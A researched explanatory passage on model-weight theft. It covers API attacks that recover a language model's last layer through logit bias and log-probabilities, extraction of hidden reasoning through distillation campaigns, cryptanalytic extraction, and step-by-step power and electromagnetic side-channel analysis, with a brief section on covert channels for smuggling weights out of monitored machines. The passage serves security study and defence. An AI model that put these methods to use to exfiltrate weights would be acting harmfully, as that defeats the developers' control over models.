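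The same data also reveal the matrix W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. The columns for A and B form a stolen version of W equal to W · G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors (3, 1) and (1, 2). The attacker doesn't know G, but the stolen matrix works as well as the original if the hidden vectors change to match. For prompt C, the matching vector is (1, −1), and multiplying the stolen matrix by it gives 2, −1, 1 and 5, as before. No query can distinguish the two versions, because (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g) equals W · g for every hidden vector g.

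In practice, the attacker collects more prompts than the width requires and combines their scores to reduce errors. If H contains all the hidden vectors, the score matrix is Q = W · H. Its singular value decomposition is Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ, so U · Σ = W · G, where G = H · V.

The attacker can narrow G down further. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that multiplication by W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape determines W up to a rotation. This roughly halves the number of unknowns in G. Carlini and colleagues proved that such a reconstruction is possible but had no efficient method. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm for fitting the ellipsoid to a model's log-probabilities.

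### Getting the scores from a real interface

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned raw scores. Several returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. For token i this is:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … )

The subtracted term is the same for every token in an answer, so it cancels when the attacker compares two tokens. The attacker still needs to see tokens that are not among the most likely. Some services made this possible by offering a logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to the score of a chosen token. Customers use it to make a model favour or avoid certain words. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens.

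An attacker picks the most likely token R as a reference and adds a large bias B to token i so that both appear in the answer. If yᵢ and y_R are the log-probabilities that come back, then:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

An interface that shows five log-probabilities gives four such differences per query. The attacker never learns z_R itself, but the differences are enough for the attack. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that one complete set of scores takes 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An attacker who wants only the width needs scores for just slightly more tokens than the width. Once the attacker has enough complete sets to describe the whole space of possible scores, a few thousand scores determine all the others. For a model with a width of 4,096, that cuts the queries per prompt to about 800.

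Hiding the log-probabilities slows the attack, but it still works if the attacker can bias tokens. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model chooses it, and the bias needed reveals how far the token's score was below the top score. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this search took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were visible.

### What the attacks cost and what the companies changed

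Carlini and colleagues tested the method on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
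| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights. After allowing for the unknown G, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. Random numbers would have been off by about 0.02 on the open models they used for comparison. The secrecy about GPT-3.5 had limited effect, because Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and, in the same month, published an estimate of about 4,096 for the width of gpt-3.5-turbo.

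A blog post by the same team, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted queries that use a logit bias and ask for log-probabilities at the same time. By the researchers' estimate, an attack is about ten times cheaper when queries can combine the two, so the change made attacks more expensive but did not prevent them. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, and its models were not vulnerable.

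OpenAI's interface still had both features more than a year later, at least in a limited form. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes the interface as offering a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, and explains how to find any other token's log-probability by repeated queries.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a later attack that needs even less, only a logit bias and the chosen token. It also recovers the amount common to all the scores, which earlier attacks could not. Suppose two tokens have scores of 30 and 28, or of 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the scores matters. But 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers just below 32 twice as finely as numbers just above it. If the attacker adds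 biases that lift both tokens close to 32 and give the second a tiny advantage, rounding erases the advantage in the first case and preserves it in the second. The model therefore chooses a different token in each case, so the attacker can tell which pair of scores is the real one.

In a test on a small model, Chen and Gong recovered the complete last layer of 512 × 64 weights, up to the same kind of unknown G. That layer has about 33,000 weights, compared with 131 million in the last layer of the smallest LLaMA. Their method also assumes that the same prompt always produces exactly the same scores. The method succeeded on all 128 test prompts for a small Qwen model in each of three serving programs, but a service that spreads requests over replicas with slightly different arithmetic would be harder to attack.

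### Why the method stops at one layer

The last layer of the smallest LLaMA holds 4,096 × 32,000 weights, just under 2 percent of the model's 7 billion. In the version with 65 billion weights, the share is 0.4 percent. The share falls because the last layer grows in proportion to the model's width, while most other matrices grow with the square of the width, and larger models also have more of these matrices. The last layer of a one-trillion-weight model with a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 100,000 would hold less than 0.2 percent of the weights.

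An attacker can't answer prompts with this layer alone, because the hidden vectors it needs come from layers the attacker doesn't have. The width is more useful because it roughly indicates the size of the whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and valued the result mainly as proof that precise theft from a commercial model was possible.

The attack relies on the last layer being linear, so a mixture of hidden vectors produces the same mixture of scores. The layers below contain steps that break this rule, such as replacing negative values with zero, and counting dimensions after such a step doesn't reveal the weights. The *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* post says that even one such step prevents the method from reaching a second layer. It says a direct extension would probably never recover a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a different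 kind of attack.

Khilar offers another reason, which is that many weights further down do not affect the output. In a toy model with a width of 64, the inputs varied in only 8 dimensions, and 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change in ways that had no effect on any answer. This rules out an exact copy, but a thief does not need one, because any weights that give the same answers would work just as well. The result also depends on the toy inputs varying in so few dimensions, and the paper leaves open how far it applies to realistic models. The lack of a workable method for the non-linear layers is the more important protection.

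### Whole networks, but only small ones

Researchers can recover the weights of some simpler networks from their outputs with a method called cryptanalytic extraction, which treats the network like a cipher and its weights like the key. It works best on networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network is linear almost everywhere, with a bend wherever one of its units switches on or off.

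Suppose a network has a single unit and computes y = 2 · max(0, 3x − 6). The output is zero until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1. An attacker who tries different values of x can find the bend at 2 and measure the slope of 6. The bend shows that the unit's bias is −2 times its weight, and the slope shows that the two weights multiply to 6. The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 3 and 2 or 1 and 6, but both versions give the same outputs. In a network with many input variables, each unit's bends form a flat boundary, and the direction of that boundary gives the ratios between the unit's weights. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the process on the second.

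A small error in the first layer shifts every bend that the attacker looks for later, so the attack needs high precision. Qaiss and colleagues note that the efficient attacks of this kind typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and only work on fairly small or simple ReLU networks. They consider these attacks inapplicable to their own targets, which are image classifiers that use 16-bit arithmetic, have up to 21 layers, and are still tiny compared with a language model.

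Carlini and colleagues list further obstacles in production language models. The attacker has to choose whole tokens and can't change an input by a tiny amount to look for a bend. The models contain attention and other components that these attacks can't handle, many use functions other than ReLU, and the interface returns numbers of limited precision. The researchers, some of whom had worked on the earlier attacks, describe the typical target of those attacks as a three-layer network with 100 units.

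Researchers have since relaxed some of the conditions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, and finds that the effort grows only polynomially, even if the attacker sees just the top few scores. Work presented at Eurocrypt 2025 used only the network's final label, such as "cat", and also claimed polynomial effort. Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this for deep networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). With labels alone, the attacker has to see certain units switch between on and off, which becomes exponentially harder as layers are added. The paper proposes using interactions between layers to get around part of the problem.

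Two papers from September 2026, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, drop the requirement that the attacker know the network's structure. Both cite a CRYPTO 2026 paper on networks with non-linear activations, so the restriction to ReLU may be weakening too. The difference in size between the networks these attacks target and frontier models is a much larger obstacle. The method also needs bends in the network's output as a continuous input varies, which have no obvious counterpart for text.

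### Distillation copies what a model does

A competitor who mainly wants a model that behaves like the original can use distillation instead of calculating the weights. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls the model that produces the training data the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The student often starts from the weights of an open-weight model.

Distillation doesn't push the student's weights towards the teacher's. It only trains the student to give similar answers on the examples in the training data, and the toy model above shows that even models with identical answers can have different weights. The student may fail on tasks that the examples don't cover, while someone who stole the weights would also get the teacher's abilities on those tasks.

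Distillation can start with very little data. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. Those examples could refine a working model's skills, but they contained far too little information to determine o1's weights.

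The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. OpenAI's safety concern is that a student model can learn dangerous skills, such as hacking, without the teacher model's safeguards.

Recent disputes concern the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Companies hide it because it shows abandoned attempts and corrections, which makes it better training material than the answer alone. Some services send it to the customer in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request, so the company doesn't have to store it. In August 2026, researchers showed that a weaker model from the same company would write out the contents when given the encrypted block. The attack worked against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the companies changed their interfaces. Infosecurity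 Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports a related flaw in the feature that shortens long conversations, which OpenAI fixed on 23 October.

OpenAI says that people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI were at the core of a campaign to extract such reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the campaign began on 1 July 2026 and peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI stopped it by 28 July. It didn't say how many attempts succeeded, and it found no broken encryption or direct access to stored conversations. In September, Anthropic similarly accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. Neither company alleges that anyone took weights.

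The evidence that these campaigns shaped a finished product is weaker. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* dates the model's release to 16 July, before the peak of the campaign. Requests made after that date can't have contributed to that version, although earlier ones might have. In the August attack, researchers gave several open-weight models 90 questions along with the first few words of a proprietary model's hidden reasoning. Kimi K3 continued the reasoning in ways strikingly similar to the original, while a DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines did not. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* quotes the researchers' caveat that the work "cannot causally establish distillation".

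In October, The Information reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays the report, which relies on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. The Indian Express article also says that new measures at Anthropic have cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that the average success rate of attempts to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent for the original GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both figures are self-reported, and OpenAI's covers only the theft of hidden reasoning, so competitors can still train on the answers that customers see.

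## How can a chip's power use or radio emission reveal a weight?

A model's answers reveal little about its weights, partly because they show only the result of a long calculation. The chip's power use changes at every step of that calculation. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that a circuit's power use depends on the activity of its individual transistors, so a recording of it contains information about the data being processed. Someone who knows the inputs and records many runs can use the recordings to test guesses for one weight at a time. Researchers developed this method in the 1990s to steal secret keys from smart cards.

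### Why changing a bit takes power

A chip represents a bit as a voltage on a wire, usually high for 1 and low for 0. The wire and the transistors connected to it hold a little electric charge, like a tiny capacitor. To change the bit from 0 to 1, the chip draws current from the power supply to charge this capacitor. To change it back, the chip drains the charge to ground. A bit that stays the same needs hardly any current. Standaert, in *Introduction to Side-Channel Attacks*, gives the average power that goes into these changes:

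P = C · V² · p · f

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and p the probability that a bit changes from 0 to 1 in a clock cycle. C, V and f stay roughly constant while the chip works, but p depends on the data.

An attacker can measure the current by putting a small resistor in the supply line and sampling the voltage across it with an oscilloscope, typically at least a billion times per second. The recording made while the device processes one input is called a trace.

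The current also produces a magnetic field, so an attacker can hold a small coil near the chip and leave the supply line alone. According to the Biot-Savart law, a short piece of wire of length dl that carries a current I contributes this much to the field at a distance r:

dB = μ · I · dl × r̂ / (4πr²)

The constant μ describes how the surrounding material responds to magnetism, and r̂ is the direction from the wire to the coil. The field is proportional to the current, so it also depends on the data. It shows the current's direction, whereas a power measurement shows only its size. A coil over one part of the chip also picks up less interference from the other parts.

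Changing currents also send out radio waves, which travel further. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses a common formula for the distance beyond which these waves dominate, a region called the far field. The formula is R = 2D²/λ, where D is the size of the radiating object and λ is the wavelength. At 1 gigahertz the wavelength is 30 cm, so the far field of an object 30 cm long begins about 60 cm away. Most attacks on weights use a probe right next to the chip, where the signal is much stronger.

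### Two ways to predict the signal

To test a guess, the attacker needs a leakage model, a formula that predicts the signal from the value the chip is processing. The two common models count bits. The Hamming weight of a number is how many ones it has in binary. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many bits change when one replaces the other. The numbers 6 (0110) and 9 (1001) both have a Hamming weight of 2, but the Hamming distance between them is 4 because all four bits change.

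Correlation power analysis (CPA) takes its name from Brier, Clavier and Olivier's *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, which assumes that the power W rises in a straight line with the Hamming distance:

W = a · HD(R, D) + b

D is the new value, R is the value it replaces, a is the extra power per changed bit, and b covers everything else the chip is doing, including noise. If R is zero, the Hamming distance equals the Hamming weight of D, so the Hamming weight model is a special case. Some chips make R zero by clearing the bus, a set of shared wires, before each transfer. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) explains that Hamming weight usually fits a value travelling over a bus, while Hamming distance fits a value that overwrites another in a register, a small storage slot inside a processor.

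Both models simplify the physics by treating every bit alike and giving a change from 1 to 0 the same power use as a change from 0 to 1, although the supply current peaks when the capacitor charges. Brier and colleagues still found correlations of 60 to more than 90 percent on a wide variety of chips.

In a neural network, the useful values to predict are the running sums. A chip can't add thousands of products in one step, so it starts with zero and adds them a few at a time. In the simplest case it adds one product per step:

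z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

Here w(i) is a weight, x(i) is the input it multiplies, and z(i) is the sum so far. Qaiss and colleagues build both leakage models on this sum:

Hamming weight model: L = HW(z(i+1))

Hamming distance model: L = HW(z(i) ⊕ z(i+1))

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the first two weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 2 and 3. The sum goes from 0 to 6 and then to 9. At the second step, the first model predicts a signal of 2, and the second predicts a signal of 4.

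The running sums let the attacker work on one weight at a time. *BarraCUDA* considers 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, which allows 35,330 values. Many image-recognition networks use groups of nine weights called kernels. An attacker who could see only a kernel's final sum would have to test every combination of nine weights, about 10⁴¹ in all. With the running sums, the attacker tests 35,330 candidates for each of the nine weights, or about 318,000 in total.

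### Correlation power analysis, step by step

CPA uses the following steps:

1. Run the model on many different known inputs and record a trace of each run.
2. Find the moment in the traces when the chip adds the product that contains the target weight.
3. For each candidate weight, calculate the sum the chip would have produced for each input, and turn it into a predicted signal with the leakage model.
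4. Compare the predictions with the recorded signals and keep the candidate that correlates best.
5. Use that weight to calculate the sums for the next one, and go back to step 2.

The comparison uses Pearson's correlation coefficient. If p stands for the predictions, t for the recorded signals, and a bar for an average, it is:

r = Σ (p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ (p − p̄)² · Σ (t − t̄)² )

The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on the units or the baseline, so the attacker doesn't need to know a or b. In some set-ups the recorded signal falls when more bits are set, which makes the correlation negative. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) therefore picks the candidate with the largest absolute correlation.

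Suppose the secret weight is 3, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the measurement has no noise. The products are 3, 6, 9 and 15, which have Hamming weights of 2, 2, 2 and 4. If the equipment reads 10 units plus half a unit per set bit, the attacker records 11, 11, 11 and 12. The table gives the predicted Hamming weights for four candidate values of the secret weight.

| Input | Recorded signal | Candidate 1 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 5 | Candidate 6 |
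|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.58** | **1** | **0.17** | **1** |

For candidate 1, the predictions differ from their average by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the signals differ from theirs by −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 0.5, and dividing that by √(1 × 0.75) gives 0.58.

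Candidate 3, the correct weight, gets a perfect score, but so does candidate 6. Doubling a number in binary adds a zero at the end, so the products for 6 always have as many ones as those for 3. The attacker can't tell the two apart, however many positive inputs they try. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, that such ties arise because multiplication is linear. Brier and colleagues point out that the non-linear tables ciphers use to scramble bits remove a similar ambiguity between keys.

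The tie disappears if the register already holds a known number other than zero. If it holds 1, the sums for weight 3 are 4, 7, 10 and 16, with Hamming weights of 1, 3, 2 and 1. For weight 6 they are 7, 13, 19 and 31, with Hamming weights of 3, 3, 3 and 5. The correlation between the two series is about −0.52, so the attacker can easily tell the weights apart. However, the first weight's product is added to an empty register, so the tie remains. The Hamming distance model doesn't break it, because it makes the same predictions as the Hamming weight model when the register starts at zero.

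Real recordings also contain noise, which lowers the score of the correct candidate. If s is the typical variation caused by the target value and n is the variation from everything else, the expected correlation is:

ρ = s / √(s² + n²)

With ten times as much noise as signal, the correct weight's correlation is about 0.1. A wrong candidate whose predictions are unrelated to the signal still gets a correlation of around 1/√N by chance, where N is the number of traces. With 100 traces that is also 0.1, so the correct weight is hard to distinguish from the wrong ones. With 10,000 traces, chance correlations fall to about 0.01 and the correct weight stands out.

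Other circuits working at the same moment also add noise. If the attacker can predict only 4 of the 32 bits that the chip handles together, the formula of Brier and colleagues gives a correlation nearly three times lower than if all 32 were predictable. This matters a great deal on GPUs because they run 32 or more calculations in parallel. *Kraken* therefore adds up the predicted signals of all 32 calculations in a group, where earlier work predicted only one. It also combines measurements from several moments in the same trace. A language model multiplies the same weights with every token in a prompt, so a single run with a long prompt gives the attacker many measurements of each weight.

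### From one weight to the next layer

The attacker can reuse the same traces for every weight, looking at a later moment each time. Suppose the attacker has found that the first weight is 3, and the first two inputs in one run are 2 and 4. The sum is then 6 before the chip adds the second product. If the second weight is 1, the new sum is 10, a Hamming distance of 2 from 6. If it is 5, the new sum is 26, a distance of 3. The attacker makes such predictions for every candidate and every trace, then correlates them as before. The attacker recovers the bias last, from the moment when the chip adds it to the finished sum.

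Some chips add several products at once, which makes the weights harder to guess. The GPU code that *BarraCUDA* examines for 8-bit weights multiplies up to four weights by their inputs and adds all the products in a single instruction. The chip doesn't produce a sum after each product, so the attacker has to guess all four weights together, from 256⁴ or about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker who can choose the inputs can set three of them to zero, so that only one weight affects the sum and 256 candidates remain.

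Once the attacker has recovered the first layer's weights, they can calculate that layer's outputs for each recorded run. These outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the attacker can repeat the attack there, and then on the third layer. But the attacker can no longer choose the inputs freely, and one wrong weight makes the predictions for later weights less accurate. Rounding adds further errors because it can give two neighbouring candidates the same sum.

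### What the attacker must have

According to the survey by Horváth and colleagues, existing attacks assume that the attacker is physically close to the device and that the device has no countermeasures against them. The survey gives the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal the model inside. An employee of a cloud provider could also get close enough. The attacker may have to open the device to get a good signal. For example, the *BarraCUDA* team removed the heatsinks from two small Nvidia computers and cooled them with an external fan.

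The attacker must also know the exact numbers that enter the layer. This is easy if they supply an image, but harder with a language model, which turns each token into a list of numbers learned during training. Someone who knows the prompt therefore doesn't necessarily know the inputs. *Kraken* assumes that the attacker knows them.

To predict the sums, an attacker must know the architecture and the order in which the chip adds the products. Parts of the architecture may be visible in the traces, since different types of layer produce different patterns, but highly parallel chips blur these patterns. The order depends on the software. *BarraCUDA* analysed Nvidia's program without its source code, by translating the compiled version into a readable list of instructions.

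The attacker has to line up the traces so that the same reading in each one shows the same calculation. A GPU doesn't start its tasks at exactly the same time in every run, and its clock varies slightly. The attacker can take a distinctive stretch of one trace and shift the others until they match it best. *Kraken* also averages each reading over three to five clock cycles to collect a signal that has spread out in time.

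Finally, the weights have to stay the same across all the traces, or the attacker would be mixing measurements of different values. A deployed model's weights stay fixed until the developer installs a new version, but during training they change after every batch.

### Profiled attacks

Plain CPA assumes that the device leaks according to a simple bit count. In a profiled attack, the attacker instead loads known weights onto an identical device they control, records traces, and learns what signal each value produces. They then use these signals to interpret traces from the victim's device.

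Attackers can use the second device in different ways. The *BarraCUDA* team used one mainly to find where to place the probe and when each weight leaks. The team recorded one set of traces with a fixed weight and another with a randomly changing weight, then used a statistical test to find when the two sets clearly differed. The attack itself used ordinary correlation. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) also uses correlation, but lets the attacker replace the Hamming weight model with one learned by profiling.

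A template attack uses statistical models of the signal instead of correlation. The attacker records many traces for each class of values and builds a template from their average signal and the noise around it. The attacker then compares each new trace with the templates to estimate how likely each class is. Standaert writes that researchers usually consider this the most powerful kind of side-channel attack in theory, since it uses the most information.

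Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, used templates to recover a 32-bit weight exactly. They attacked an Arm Cortex-M4, a small processor for embedded devices, running at 7.37 megahertz. It ran a network with 67 weights, and they targeted only the first weight of the first layer, which they had set to 1.43. The processor multiplied this weight by a known input at the start of each run.

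For profiling, they recorded 50,000 traces with 500 random sets of weights. They picked the five moments at which the signal depended most on the product, and sorted the traces by the product's Hamming weight to make the templates. They then loaded the fixed target network and recorded 5,000 traces with random inputs. For every candidate weight, they calculated the Hamming weight of each product and checked how well the trace matched the template for that class. With a single moment per trace, the score would be:

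score = − Σ (t − μ)² / (2σ²)

Here t is the recorded signal, μ is the average in the template, and σ is the size of the noise. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest score. At the first of the five moments, the noise was two to three times as large as the difference between neighbouring classes, so one trace gave little information and the researchers had to add up the scores from many traces.

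Testing every possible 32-bit number would have taken too long, so the researchers searched in three stages. They started with 40,001 evenly spaced candidates between −2 and 2 and considered only the upper bits of each product. The six best were close to 1.43, 0.715, 0.3575, 0.1787, 0.0894 and −1.43. The true weight was about 1.43, and the next four candidates are roughly that weight divided by 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is the same problem as with candidates 3 and 6. Halving a floating-point number changes only the exponent, the part that sets the scale, and leaves most of the bits the same. In the second stage, the researchers refined all six candidates and took the best one. In the last, they used all 32 bits to compare 22,550 exact values, including versions doubled or halved several times.

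The attack found the exact weight in 64 percent of trials with 38 traces, in 99 percent with 171, and in every trial with 263 or more. These percentages come from 100 random selections out of the same 5,000 traces, so they don't show how well the method works for other weights. When the attack used the traces in the order the researchers had recorded them, it chose the true weight divided by 256 until it had 446 traces.

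The conditions also favoured the attack. The researchers used the same circuit board for profiling and for the attack, and they didn't establish whether the templates would work on another board of the same type. The processor signalled the start of each run, which made the traces easy to align, and it carried out each multiplication in software, using many separate instructions. The average signal varied almost linearly with the Hamming weight, as the simple model assumes. The paper reports no plain CPA attack on the same traces, so it's unclear how much the profiling helped.

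### Side channels and covert channels

In all these attacks, the device leaks information unintentionally and the attacker only observes it. With a covert channel, by contrast, someone first implants software or hardware that can read the secret, and the implant deliberately sends it out in a way that nobody is monitoring. For example, a program could keep a chip busy to send a 1 and leave it idle to send a 0, while a receiver outside measures the chip's power use or radio emission.

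In a covert channel, the implant can send the stored bits in order, with extra bits to correct errors, so the receiver doesn't need a leakage model or a list of candidates. But the implant must first have access to the secret, and a thief with that much access could normally copy the file over the network much faster. So a covert channel is mainly useful if the machine has no outside connection or the owner watches it closely.

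An implant that sends 1,000 bits per second would need about 127 years to transmit a half-terabyte copy of the weights, but only about a quarter of a second to transmit a 256-bit encryption key. The thief would still have to obtain the encrypted weights by some other route.

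## What have physical side-channel attacks recovered from real hardware?

A report that someone extracted a model through a side channel can mean that the attacker learned only the architecture, recovered some of the weights (often a few hundred out of millions), or recovered all the weights accurately enough for the copy to work. Only the last result is comparable to copying the weight file.

The 2024 survey by Horváth and colleagues lists 27 physical attacks on neural networks. Twelve recover only the architecture, eleven recover weights, and four recover the network's inputs. Ten of the eleven weight attacks targeted microcontrollers or FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can configure), and the other, *BarraCUDA*, targeted a small GPU. Most of the weight attacks were demonstrated on a single kernel of nine weights, and none targeted a language model.

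### Learning the architecture

Attackers can often infer a network's architecture from the patterns that different layers leave in physical measurements of the chip. In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* (2022), Maia, Xiao and colleagues measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable to infer the types and number of layers. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs trained networks inside devices. They recovered the settings that define each layer, such as its type and size, but no weights. Such attacks should work about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, because the chip performs much the same operations whatever the weights are.

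Attackers usually narrow the search by assuming that the network follows a common design. Horváth and colleagues tested one such assumption, that kernels are square. A kernel of height a and width b that moves one pixel at a time over an image of H × W pixels needs this many multiplications:

multiplications = a · b · (H − a + 1) · (W − b + 1)

For a 224 × 224-pixel image, a 2 × 2 kernel needs 198,916 multiplications and a 1 × 4 kernel needs 198,016, a difference of less than half a percent. On an FPGA board, the two kernels' traces looked almost the same, but a slight difference in timing distinguished them. An attacker who assumed a square kernel would have got the architecture wrong if the kernel was 1 × 4, and could then have failed to recover the weights.

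Learning the architecture can be enough if the attacker recognises a public network whose weights they can download. If the weights are secret, the attacker mainly uses the architecture to prepare for correlation power analysis (CPA).

### CSI NN: small trained networks on microcontrollers

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) attacked neural networks running on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. Fitness trackers and smart-home devices use similar chips. The team opened the chip's package and held a probe close to the chip. They had trained the networks beforehand on another computer. Most were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The attacker didn't know the architecture but could supply random inputs, and signals at the start and end of each computation made the probe's recordings easy to align.

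Timing alone revealed which activation function each layer used. Across 2,000 measurements per function on the Atmel chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. The averages for tanh and sigmoid are close, but the fastest tanh run took 52 microseconds, compared with 152 for the fastest sigmoid run.

The researchers then used CPA to find the weights. An 8-bit chip handles a 32-bit number as four bytes, so an attacker can recover the number piece by piece. One piece contains the seven leading bits of the mantissa, which holds a floating-point number's digits, so it has only 128 possible values. About 1,000 traces were enough to identify the correct value in most of the examples.

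In one test, the attack chose the wrong bits for a weight of 0.89 but still estimated it well. With seven bits, the nearest available values are about 0.8867 and 0.8906. The exact binary form of 0.89 begins with the bits of the lower value, but the attack picked the higher one, which is closer to 0.89. Someone stealing an encryption key needs every bit to be right, but a network can usually tolerate an error of 0.0006 in a weight.

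In *CSI NN*, Batina and colleagues report recovering the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the functions and the weights. For a small network, these are enough to build a working model, and among the experiments described here, this one has the strongest claim to having recovered one. They argue that the method also works on larger networks because the effort grows only in proportion to the network's size. In a later survey, Horváth and colleagues, including Batina, treat this claim about larger networks as a hypothesis. They point out that most earlier attacks recovered only the first layer, and that errors there carry over into later layers.

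### BarraCUDA: part of an image network on small GPUs

*BarraCUDA* claims to present the first physical side-channel attack that recovers weights from a GPU. The attack targeted two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, each running a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of weights. The attacker knew the network's architecture and had an identical device to prepare on.

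The researchers filled the network with random weights, at least for the tests with 16-bit numbers. Trained weights should leak in the same way, so this doesn't undermine the recovery itself. But a random network can't recognise anything, so the experiment couldn't show whether the recovered layers would still work in a trained network.

The best place for the probe was sometimes near capacitors rather than above the chip. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers put it between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit, where placement was easier and the signal was good enough. On the newer Orin Nano, the same probe picked up no GPU signal above the chip but a usable one beside nearby capacitors.

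| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPU clock | 920 MHz | 625 MHz |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, in two layers | 316, in one layer |

The number of traces varied widely from one weight to another, which may be why *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), another survey, gives about 15 million for the Jetson Nano. The 9,564 parameters are well under 1 percent of the network. At six minutes each, they would take about 40 days to calculate one after another, though several GPUs can share the work. The researchers say that recovering the whole network would take more computing power than they have, but not more than a well-funded company or state has.

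On the Orin Nano, the researchers stopped after the first layer. In deeper layers, the GPU adds the products of four weights at once, and an attacker can't directly set the three unwanted inputs to zero. The paper suggests recording many more runs with random images and keeping those in which the unwanted inputs happen to be zero. ReLU helps because it outputs many zeros. If each input had an independent 50% chance of being zero, all three would be zero in about one run out of eight, so 300,000 usable traces would take about 2.4 million runs. The researchers didn't test this on a deeper layer.

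*BarraCUDA* recovered some weights, but not a working model, and the attacker already knew the architecture. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access to their devices.

### Kraken: a better leakage model for GPUs

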